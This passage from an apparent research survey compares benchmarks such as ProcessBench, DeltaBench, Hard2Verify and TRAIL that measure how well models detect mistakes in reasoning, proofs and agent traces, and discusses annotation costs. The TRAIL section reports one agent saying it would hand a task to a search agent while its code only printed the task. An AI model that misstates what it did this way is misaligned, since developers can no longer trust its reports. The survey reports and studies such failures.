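Checking each step separately gives a detector more chances both to find the mistake and to raise a false alarm. On the bracket puzzles, for example, GPT-4 passed 98% of the sound traces but located only 7% of the mistakes when it judged whole traces. When it gave one verdict per step, it passed 79% of the sound traces and located 41% of the mistakes. When it reasoned at length before each verdict, it located 44% of the mistakes but passed only 14% of the sound traces.

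To test repair separately, the researchers gave a program the labeled location of each mistake. The program kept the steps before the mistake, had PaLM 2 rewrite the mistaken step with some randomness until it came out differently, up to eight times, and then let it finish the trace. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the program restarted from a randomly chosen step. It also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong, since some traces with right answers contain mistakes too.

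Knowing the mistake's location at least roughly doubled the number of repairs, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" in the title overstates the result. The benefit also depends on the model's initial accuracy. For object tracking, Tyen and colleagues calculate that repair would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%. In simulations with imperfect detectors, the gains on wrong answers exceeded the losses on right ones for most puzzles once the detector correctly located 60% to 70% of mistakes, which is more than GPT-4 managed overall.

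### ProcessBench and its annotators

*ProcessBench*, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, collects mistakes on problems that people wrote. It has 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sources include Olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, whereas PRM800K and BIG-Bench Mistake each took their mistakes from a single model.

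The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed a qualifying exam, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The annotators looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid. Three annotators first labelled each solution, and the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth if needed until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. They suspect that many of these involved especially hard problems, which would make the remaining solutions somewhat easier than the original sample.

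### Right answers with wrong steps

Annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right final answer, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A model can still reach the right answer after a wrong step if it never uses the wrong result, or if it restores what it lost without saying so, as PaLM 2 did with "hypochlorite".

These percentages apply to open models from 2024 and to solutions on which the annotators agreed, so they may not hold for current models. However, the rise with difficulty is consistent across the twelve models, and no model is much worse than the others.

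Hidden mistakes also make automatic step labels less reliable. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model tested in *ProcessBench*, learned from such labels. To label a step, a program has a language model continue the solution from that point several times and checks how often it reaches the right final answer. If models often reach the right answer despite a wrong step, many wrong steps receive good labels, and this happens most on hard problems.

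### Scoring the location

*ProcessBench* reports a score called F1, but calculates it differently from the F1 of precision and recall. It uses two accuracies:

- F, the share of faulty solutions for which the detector names exactly the first wrong step.
- S, the share of sound solutions that the detector passes.

The score is their harmonic mean, 2FS / (F + S).

Suppose a detector checks ten faulty and ten correct solutions. It flags the first wrong step in six of the faulty solutions, flags a different step in two and passes the other two. It passes nine of the correct solutions. Then F is 0.6, S is 0.9, and the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72. If only the verdicts counted, the two misplaced flags would also count as catches. The detector would then have eight catches and one false alarm, for a higher ordinary F1 of 16/19, or 0.84.

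Flagging every answer would have beaten nearly all the detectors on ReaLMistake by F1, but it scores zero here because S, the accuracy on correct solutions, is zero. The share of faulty solutions in the dataset doesn't affect the score, since each accuracy is computed on either faulty or correct solutions alone.

Detectors with similar scores can behave very differently. On OlympiadBench problems, GPT-4o located 45.8% of the mistakes and passed 58.4% of the sound solutions, for a score of 51.4. A process reward model that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K scored 50.7, locating only 35.7% of the mistakes but passing 87.3% of the sound solutions. For someone whose solutions are mostly sound, the trained model would waste far less time, because it raised false alarms on about 13% of sound solutions, compared with about 42% for GPT-4o. Both accuracies are therefore worth looking up.

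### Scores in 2024

The detectors included process reward models and critics. The critics were general language models prompted to check a solution paragraph by paragraph and name the first wrong paragraph. The first three rows below are process reward models and the others are critics.

| F1 on ProcessBench, in % | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
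| Skywork (7B) | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen team's model trained on PRM800K (7B) | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Existing process reward models did worst, and their scores fell sharply on Olympiad problems. The scores of the Qwen team's own model, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, fell less. Skywork's model also builds on a Qwen maths model, so its lower scores on hard problems aren't simply due to a weaker starting point, though the two models differ in more than their training labels.

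The best critics were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini led by a wide margin. When QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o each answered once, always choosing the most likely next word, QwQ averaged 49.1, well below GPT-4o. The Qwen team describes QwQ, its own model, as competitive with GPT-4o, but that comparison uses a majority vote over eight QwQ attempts and a single GPT-4o attempt.

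### Two departures from natural text

*ProcessBench* contains natural mistakes, but its solutions were reformatted before annotators labeled them. Some models break their text into many fragments and others write long paragraphs, so "the first wrong step" would mean different things for different models. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide each solution into steps again. Qwen changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers removed any solution whose final answer had changed. Small changes that didn't affect the final answer could have remained, so an occasional mistake might come from Qwen rather than the original model. The labels would still be valid, because annotators read the edited text.

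How a solution is divided into steps also affects the score. If the false cosine identity and the rule after it had been a single step, a detector that flagged the rule would have counted as correct. Scores from datasets with different step lengths are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same formula.

The other difference is in how the researchers selected solutions. They took equal numbers with right and wrong final answers, and drew on several models to avoid relying too heavily on the weakest or strongest. Because many solutions with right answers had wrong steps, the annotated collection still has more faulty solutions (2,221) than sound ones (1,179).

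The balancing changes the mix of mistakes, though it doesn't distort the score through the base rate. About 23% of the faulty solutions reach the right final answer, and this share would be different in an unselected sample. A detector that solves the problem itself and compares answers might overlook the mistakes in these solutions but would do well on the other 77%. *ProcessBench* doesn't report separate scores for the two groups, so the published results don't show how much the mix affects a detector's score.

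### Science and logic: LSR-Ben

*LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design outside mathematics. The dataset has 3,595 solutions by 15 models to problems in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. As before, a language model divided the solutions into steps, and the researchers balanced faulty solutions with sound ones.

The annotators had bachelor's degrees, and those who labelled science problems had degrees in the relevant subject. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, they saw one another's labels and reasons and had two rounds to change their minds or object. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, half the share in *ProcessBench*. The lower share doesn't mean the labels are better, because annotators who argue until they agree aren't independent.

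Every detector that Sun and colleagues tested did worse on LSR-Ben than on maths. The language models in this table had extended reasoning switched on.

| F1, in % | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the subject matter. This is plausible for process reward models, most of which were trained only on maths. The best four missed about two thirds of the mistakes caused by wrong background knowledge, which are common in biology.

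Length is another possible cause. Solutions in LSR-Ben average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in *ProcessBench*, and finding the exact step is harder when there are more to choose from. Gemini-3.8-flash scored lowest in deductive and analogical reasoning, which have the longest solutions. Sun and colleagues didn't compare solutions of equal length, so it is unknown how much subject alone matters.

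With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the labelled first mistake in 41.7% of faulty solutions, and flagged a later step or none in 18.1%. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the figures were 16.6% and 56.7%. Some of GPT-5.5's early flags may mark real mistakes that the annotators overlooked, but they are still counted as errors here.

### Whether ProcessBench still separates strong detectors

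In these tests, the highest *ProcessBench* score for a 2025 detector is 81.0, by DeepSeek-V3.2, and the highest for a 2026 model is 84.9, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Sonnet 5 score, also reports 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, 84.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 79.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these models reaches the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024. The studies used different prompts, so a gap of a few points between studies means little, but two years of better models haven't produced a visible gain.

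In the same experiment, a four-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K scored 83.0, within two points of the Claude models and above GPT-5.6 Sol. On two collections of harder proofs, where the measure was an average of the accuracies on right and wrong solutions, the four commercial models scored between 80.7 and 86.0, while the small model scored 63.1 and 57.0. The small model is a weaker detector in general, but *ProcessBench* doesn't show this.

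Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that the small model had trained on short solutions of the same kind. It may also have trained on some of the same problems, since PRM800K includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, and *ProcessBench* took its MATH problems from that set too. The Qwen team removed such overlaps before training its own model on PRM800K.

Labelling conventions may also lower the scores of strong detectors. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as a mistake only if it affects the validity of the solution, so a detector that requires every step to be justified will flag solutions that the annotators passed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give this as one reason why their verifier, trained on stricter labels, scored only 74.9. The commercial models may lose points in the same way, though the published averages don't separate strictness from real failures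 to find a mistake. Disputed labels could also lower scores, since the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions.

*ProcessBench* still separates weak detectors from good ones. For example, the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 54.1 without extended reasoning in tests by Sun and colleagues. But the benchmark no longer ranks the strongest detectors reliably. LSR-Ben leaves strong detectors more room to improve, with a best score of 64.4, although some of that room may again be due to its labels.

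## Labels for errors in long reasoning, proofs and agent runs

The solutions in *ProcessBench* are short, and most end in an answer that a program can compare with the right one. Models now also produce work that is much longer or harder to check. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, dropping methods that fail and starting again. Annotators have to decide whether a mistake that the model later corrects still counts. A proof often has no final answer to compare, so someone has to follow the whole argument. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a search engine to carry out a task, may misread a web page early on, and the error may not show until many actions later.

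For outputs like these, researchers usually label every part of the text instead of stopping at the first wrong step. They then need a rule for labeling the parts after a mistake, and that rule affects what a detector's score means.

### Long reasoning that changes course: DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 long reasoning texts. It has 562 texts about mathematics, 373 about programming, 154 about physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 about general reasoning. The reasoning models Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generated them. The texts average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

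The mistakes in DeltaBench are natural, but the researchers selected responses that were likely to contain them. They first checked about 16,000 responses automatically, using language models as judges and, for programs, test runs. About 65% passed, and the responses given to annotators were selected from the rest. DeltaBench therefore contains few texts in which a wrong step leads to a right answer, although such texts were common among the hard problems in *ProcessBench*. It also isn't suited to measuring how often a detector rejects a text with no errors.

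Reasoning models break their text into many short paragraphs, and judging each one separately would be slow and often pointless. The researchers had GPT-4 group the paragraphs into sections, each covering one sub-task, such as analysing the problem or checking a calculation. They divided any section of more than 50 paragraphs again. The average text has 16 sections. For each section, annotators recorded whether it:

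- introduces a new strategy;
- helps to reach the right answer;
- contains an error, and if so where it starts, why it is wrong and how to correct it;
- contains a reflection, meaning a passage in which the model re-examines its work, and whether that reflection is correct.

He and colleagues don't state a rule for mistakes that the model later corrects. Since annotators judged correctness section by section and recorded reflections separately, a mistaken section presumably keeps its error label even if a later one repairs the mistake. Suppose a model divides by a quantity that may be zero in section 4, notices this in section 6 and starts again. A detector that passes section 4 because of the repair would be scored as missing an error. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find every flaw in the reasoning, but a user who only needs a sound conclusion would want the detector to ignore the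 repaired mistake. The labels show where a reflection begins but not which mistake it repairs, so one can't use them to remove the repaired mistakes and recalculate the scores.

Most attempted repairs seem to fail. On average, 67.8% of the reflections and 27% of the reasoning sections did not help the model reach the right answer. These figures depend on the outcome, so a reflection that correctly fixes one mistake may still count as useless if the model goes wrong again afterwards.

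### Scores on DeltaBench

Each detector had to identify all the mistaken sections in a text. The F1 in this table is the average of the F1 scores for each text, so it isn't the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it.

| Detector on DeltaBench, in % | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
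| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

The best detector, GPT-4-turbo, missed more than 40% of the sections with errors, and most of the sections it flagged contained no errors. On the easier task of identifying the first section with an error, it was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for GPT-4o and 29.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

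The result for o1-mini is surprising because it had the highest score on *ProcessBench*. Part of the explanation may be that reasoning models didn't do the task as asked. He and colleagues examined the failures of weak detectors and found that o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to assume a text was correct without checking it properly. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output often solved the problem themselves instead of criticising the solution. Different instructions might have helped, so these scores don't show that reasoning models can't find such mistakes. The detectors also date from early 2025 or before.

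The results for process reward models also depend on the score below which a section counts as a mistake. In the table, this cut-off is one standard deviation below the dataset average. When the researchers instead based it on the lowest 5% of scores, the F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose from 29.2 to 46.5, higher than any critic's. They consider this an overestimate because it forces the model to treat a fixed proportion of sections as wrong. But one standard deviation is also an arbitrary cut-off, so it remains unclear whether critics or process reward models are better at this task.

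Ranking sections by score avoids the problem because it needs no cut-off. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave its lowest score to a mistaken section in 49% of the texts, so someone with time to check only one section per text would do well to check the lowest-scoring one.

Critics did markedly worse on texts of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on texts of 1,000 to 3,000. The performance of process reward models varied less with length, which He and colleagues attribute to the models evaluating one section at a time instead of the whole text at once. Difficulty may also play a part, since models tend to write more on hard problems and the comparison doesn't control for difficulty. Most detectors were best at finding calculation errors and worst at noticing that the model had chosen an unsuitable approach. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on unsuitable approaches.

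The experiment is also relevant to whether shared blind spots might explain GPT-4's low recall on answers from GPT-4 in ReaLMistake. All three models that wrote the DeltaBench texts were worse at finding mistakes in their own texts than in the other models' texts, with DeepSeek-R1's score dropping by 36%. If some models' mistakes were harder to find, that could explain the drop for one or two of the models, but not easily for all three, because each model's mistakes can't be harder to find than everyone else's.

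### Proofs without an answer key: Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects mistakes that leading models of 2025 made on competition mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution, without web search or code, to each of 80 problems from contests such as the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The dataset excludes solutions that were garbled or consisted of a few very dense steps, which leaves 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. The models had to mark their own steps as they wrote, whereas *ProcessBench* and DeltaBench divided the text into steps afterwards.

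Of the solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended problems, which typically ask for a proof, so a detector can't succeed by comparing them with an answer it has computed or remembered. The annotators had the official solution but accepted any other valid approach. To count as correct, a step must have correct calculations, follow from earlier correct steps, and meet the conditions of any theorem it relies on.

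Any step that depends on a mistake also counts as wrong. The instructions to annotators give an example in which step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Step 2 counts as wrong even though its addition is right. Under this rule, annotators would have no reason to disagree about the solution in *ProcessBench* that applied a true cosine identity to a false result, because they would mark both steps wrong.

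The instructions also cover omissions, which leave no faulty line to mark. If a proof omits a case, annotators mark its conclusion as wrong. If the gap is in an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result and everything that relies on it.

By this standard, 780 of the 1,860 steps are wrong. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are correct at every step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct at every step.

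Under the rule, one mistake near the start of a proof can make ten later steps wrong. A detector gets credit for all of them if it notices the mistake and follows the consequences, and for none if it overlooks it. Early mistakes in long proofs therefore affect step-level scores more than late ones. Pandit and colleagues also set the task of naming the first wrong step, which doesn't have this problem.

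### Open and proprietary verifiers

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. Their main score, balanced F1, uses the same formula as the *ProcessBench* score. Random guessing would score 50 on the step task.

| Verifier on Hard2Verify, in % | Sound steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
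| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (open) | 97.4 | 47.7 | 64.0 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (open) | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open) | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Weak verifiers fail by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B accepted over 98% of the sound steps but also more than 85% of the wrong ones. Stronger verifiers do better almost entirely because they flag more of the wrong steps.

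Proprietary models score highest, and most open ones are well behind. But gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, roughly equals the proprietary o3 and is second only to GPT-5 at identifying the first wrong step, while the proprietary GPT-4.1 does worse than most of the open critics. The gap therefore has less to do with whether a model is open than with how well it reasons about hard mathematics. Pandit and colleagues note that the verifiers rank roughly in order of their ability to solve such problems.

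The benchmark is much harder than *ProcessBench*. On the task of naming the first wrong step, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B falls from 78.3 to 37.3 and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance and one of the weaker verifiers, accepted two steps that human annotators had marked wrong. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds for a single value and then treated it as holding for all values. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and dealt with only some of them. Every line in such an argument can look correct because the error is an omission.

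The results on self-checking are less clear than in DeltaBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions. Gemini may have a blind spot for its own mistakes, or its mistakes may be subtler than the other models'. All three verifiers caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most often.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of each model's solution steps that were correct with the share that the model judged accurately as a verifier. The verifier share was higher on nearly every problem, and they conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. This is weak evidence, however, because a verifier that accepts every step is right about exactly the steps that are correct, which makes the two shares equal. The verifier share is therefore higher whenever the model catches more mistakes than it raises false alarms, even if it misses most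 mistakes.

### More computation for the verifier

A verifier can use extra computation by reasoning for longer or by taking a vote over several attempts. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high on Hard2Verify, the balanced F1 for all steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by about 12% of its starting score.

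Voting did no better than a single judgment. The researchers collected 32 low-effort judgments of each solution from gpt-oss-20B, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random and took the majority verdict on each step. They suggest that because checking a proof is sequential work, one careful reading helps more than many hurried ones. The model may also overlook the same mistakes each time, and voting can only correct errors that vary between judgments. Voting over five judgments from GPT-4-0125 likewise helped little on ReaLMistake's fact-checking and answerability tasks.

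Scores also depended on the prompt. Some prompts asked the model for the first wrong step directly, while others asked it to judge every step, and the first one marked wrong was taken as its answer. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Comparing two verifiers with a single prompt may therefore favour one of them.

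### Rejecting a faulty proof for the wrong reason

As on ReaLMistake, a detector can reject faulty work for the wrong reason. This is harder to notice with proofs, because a long proof has many places where a detector could object.

Hard2Verify's labels show roughly how often verifiers flag errors in the wrong place. The figures below are calculated from the published rates and cover the 158 faulty solutions. Each verifier judged every step.

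| Verifier | Faulty solutions rejected | First wrong step located | Rejected, but first flag elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 126 | 81 | 45 |
| o3 | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 55 |

GPT-5 rejected 94% of the faulty solutions, but in more than a quarter of those rejections it first flagged a different step from the one the annotators had marked. Claude Sonnet 4 did this in more than half of its rejections. A mismatch doesn't always mean that the verifier's reason was bad. The verifier may have overlooked the first mistake but correctly objected to a later one, or it may have flagged a real earlier fault that the annotators missed. A verifier can also flag the right step but misdescribe the error, and the step labels wouldn't show this.

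Testing whether a verifier has understood a mistake requires comparing its explanation with a description of the mistake. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tried this on Olympiad problems. They used three existing collections of proofs that language models had written and human experts had judged. In two, the experts had scored each proof from 0 to 7, and the researchers counted any proof scoring below 7 as faulty. None of the collections had usable descriptions of the mistakes.

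They first tested two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models on verdicts alone. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of faulty proofs rejected. Scores fell in a fairly narrow range, from 76.6% for the open Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. As on Hard2Verify, the smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more faulty proofs, on average 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models. False alarm rates were almost the same for both groups.

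One of the three prompts was an instruction to check the proof strictly, step by step. With this prompt, most models accepted hardly any faulty proofs but also rejected many sound ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27 points. A model that becomes more likely to reject any proof will reject more faulty ones whether or not it identifies their errors, and verdict labels count those rejections as correct in both cases.

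### Matching a claimed mistake to a known one

Naik and colleagues therefore needed to know what was wrong with each proof. They took 140 faulty proofs from one of the collections, gave GPT-5 Mini the official solution and marking guidelines, and had it describe the error in each. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120B to find these errors. A rejection counted only if the same model, in a separate query, judged that the verifier's explanation matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

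The search produced 12 prompts. One instructs the verifier to look for hidden leaps in logic, and another instructs it to test every stated lemma for counterexamples. Verifiers often supply a missing argument themselves and then accept the proof as if it had contained that argument. A prompt called "Proof Repair" makes use of this failing by instructing the verifier to make such repairs openly and to reject the proof if it needed any.

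With at least one of the prompts, gpt-oss-120B found the described error in 137 of the 140 proofs, missing 3 (the paper's introduction gives 5). With the strictest single prompt, it found 108. The same prompts led the smaller gpt-oss-20B to detect errors in 137 proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90. About 85% of the errors these two models detected matched the descriptions, but a score based on verdicts would have counted the rest as successes too.

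The result of 137 out of 140 shows that gpt-oss-120B can find nearly all of these errors, but it may not do so in practice. It had 12 chances per proof, and Claude Code had tuned the prompts on the same proofs. Some of the prompts also reject many sound proofs, up to 37.3% of them. Without labels, a user wouldn't know which of the 12 reports to believe.

The reference descriptions are a more basic weakness. Experts had established that each proof was faulty, but GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the errors. Naik and colleagues inspected 15 of the 140 descriptions but don't report how many were right. Even if all 15 were right, as many as 18% of the whole set could be wrong (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Wrong descriptions could lower or raise a verifier's score. If GPT-5 Mini described a harmless step as the error, a verifier that found the real error would be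 marked wrong, while one that misread the step in the same way would be marked right. A proof may also contain several errors, and a verifier that reports one missing from the description gets no credit for it.

The researchers then built a more practical verifier from 12 queries, five with one general prompt and seven with specialised ones, accepting a proof if at least eight of the replies approved it. On one of the collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, similar to the leading models. Asking the best single prompt 12 times and voting did less well, which fits the failure of repeated votes on Hard2Verify. A repeated prompt tends to miss the same faults each time, and varying the wording directs attention to others. The final test again used only verdicts, so it shows that the combination rejects more of the proofs it should, but not how often it does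 so for the right reasons.

### Agent runs: TRAIL

Agents take actions as well as write text, and developers study their work through traces, which are logs of every call to a model or a tool. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging labeled 148 traces and found 841 errors, an average of about 5.7 per trace. They recorded the log entry where each error occurs, its category, the evidence for it, a description, and its impact (low, medium or high).

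Most of the traces come from GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and combining the results. A managing agent and a search agent, both running on OpenAI's o3-mini, worked on these together. The rest come from SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported bugs in real software, which a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix.

The errors in the software traces are partly elicited, because the researchers added instructions, such as limits on output length, to make mistakes more likely. In one trace, the agent printed the full contents of a software project although its instructions allowed no more than 500 characters. This broke the rule, but without the rule the same action might have been harmless. Other errors would be errors under any instructions. In another trace, an agent said it would pass a task to the search agent but wrote code that only printed the task on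 the screen, so the search never took place.

Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors in TRAIL. About 44% of the errors in this group have a low impact, so a detector could find many errors without finding the ones that ruined a run. The impact ratings help identify serious errors, but they don't show which action caused a failed result.

Deshpande and colleagues gave eight models the whole trace and asked them to list the errors, with the location and category of each. In the table, category F1 measures how well a model identified the error categories, and joint accuracy requires both the right location and the right category. "Too long" means the traces exceeded the model's input limit.

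| Detector on TRAIL, in % | Web questions: category F1 | Web questions: location accuracy | Web questions: joint accuracy | Software: location accuracy | Software: joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| o3 | 29.6 | 53.5 | 9.2 | too long | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.7 | 37.2 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.4 | 20.4 | 4.7 | too long | too long |
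| GPT-4.1 | 21.8 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a joint accuracy of only 11% over both sources. This is the paper's headline result, but it understates how well the model detected errors. On the web questions, Gemini's location accuracy was 54.6%, three times its joint accuracy there, so it often pointed to the right entry but put the error in a different category from the annotators. The categories are not always easy to tell apart. For example, the annotators classed the agent that printed too much as a failure to handle context, but it could equally well be a failure to follow instructions. Location matters more than category to a developer who wants to know where to look.

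On the software traces, however, even location accuracy is low, probably partly because the traces are so long. The web traces average about 287,000 tokens and the software traces about 617,000, as counted for GPT-4.1, and the longest trace has 7.5 million. Even the models that accept a million tokens couldn't read the longest traces whole. Across the traces, all three measures fell as length increased, with a correlation of −0.38 for location. The poor scores therefore reflect both errors that a model read but failed to recognise and errors in text that it couldn't use. These models all date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the second problem in particular may shrink as models accept longer inputs.

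More reasoning helped slightly, raising o3's category F1 on the web questions from 26.4% at low effort to 29.6% at high effort. Results varied much more by type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 70% for runs in which the agent drifted from its goal, while nearly every model scored zero on failures to handle context.

Some of the most serious errors are too rare in the traces to give a reliable detection score. System failures, such as a failed connection to an outside service, can end a run but seldom occur. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that future researchers could alter existing traces to create such failures, which would add planted errors to a collection of real ones.

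## What expert labels cost and how far they can be trusted

Most of the scores in the last three sections come from comparing detectors with human labels. To produce these labels, people had to read each output closely enough to find its mistakes. This work is slow and expensive, which helps explain why the collections are small. People also miss mistakes and sometimes flag correct text, so a detector can lose points for a correct judgment.

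### Reported costs

Some researchers report hours, some report money, and some report only how many outputs they had to discard. The table below keeps their units. It includes two collections not yet discussed. *ROSCOE* (2022) provides automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, and its developers compared those scores with human judgments. For *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had specialists check claims from long research reports written by AI agents that had searched the web.

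| Collection | Reported cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE | about 2.5 minutes an example | recruiting and training annotators |
| ReaLMistake | about 90 hours for 900 answers, or 6 minutes each | two weeks of training; designing the tasks |
| DeepFact | over 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each, at about $30 an hour | running the AI agents that wrote and checked the reports |
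| CriticGPT's reviewers | about 50 minutes a critique | finding and training people who can judge code |
| Hard2Verify | over 500 hours for 200 solutions, or about 2.5 hours each | pay; recruitment |
| DeltaBench | about $15 an item, with several annotators and reviewers | automatic screening of about 16,000 responses |
| ProcessBench | at least three annotators a solution; about 30% discarded | hours and pay |
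| LSR-Ben | three annotators a solution, plus discussion; about 15% discarded | hours and pay |

The longest time per item is 60 times the shortest, mainly because the annotators read very different material. An Olympiad proof took Pandit and colleagues' annotators an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. These averages come to 510 hours for 200 proofs, so the published total of "over 500 hours" probably covers little beyond grading and review, although the researchers also ran a pilot study and checked samples themselves.

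Training annotators can take longer than the labelling itself. ReaLMistake's 14 annotators spent 90 hours labelling, or about six and a half hours each, after two weeks of training. If each of them practised for even one full working day in those two weeks, the practice took longer than the labelling. Kamoi and colleagues don't report the hours of practice, but a budget of six minutes an answer, which covers only the labelling, would probably be too small for a similar collection.

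### The cost of one confirmed error

To test how many mistakes a detector finds, researchers need faulty outputs, and they have to read sound ones to get them. Suppose that reading an output takes time t, that a share b of the outputs is faulty (the base rate), and that the researchers keep a share k after discarding those they can't label with confidence. Then

time per confirmed error = t / (b × k).

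ReaLMistake has about 650 faulty answers, so its 90 hours of annotation come to about 8 minutes for each. The discarded cases barely change this figure, since the researchers kept 96%. If only 5% of the answers had been faulty, the same six minutes of reading per answer would have taken 2 hours for each faulty one, with 114 minutes spent on the 19 sound answers read along with it.

The next table applies the formula to collections with enough published figures. It assumes that every model's answers took the average time.

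| Collection | Time per output | Share faulty | Time per faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|
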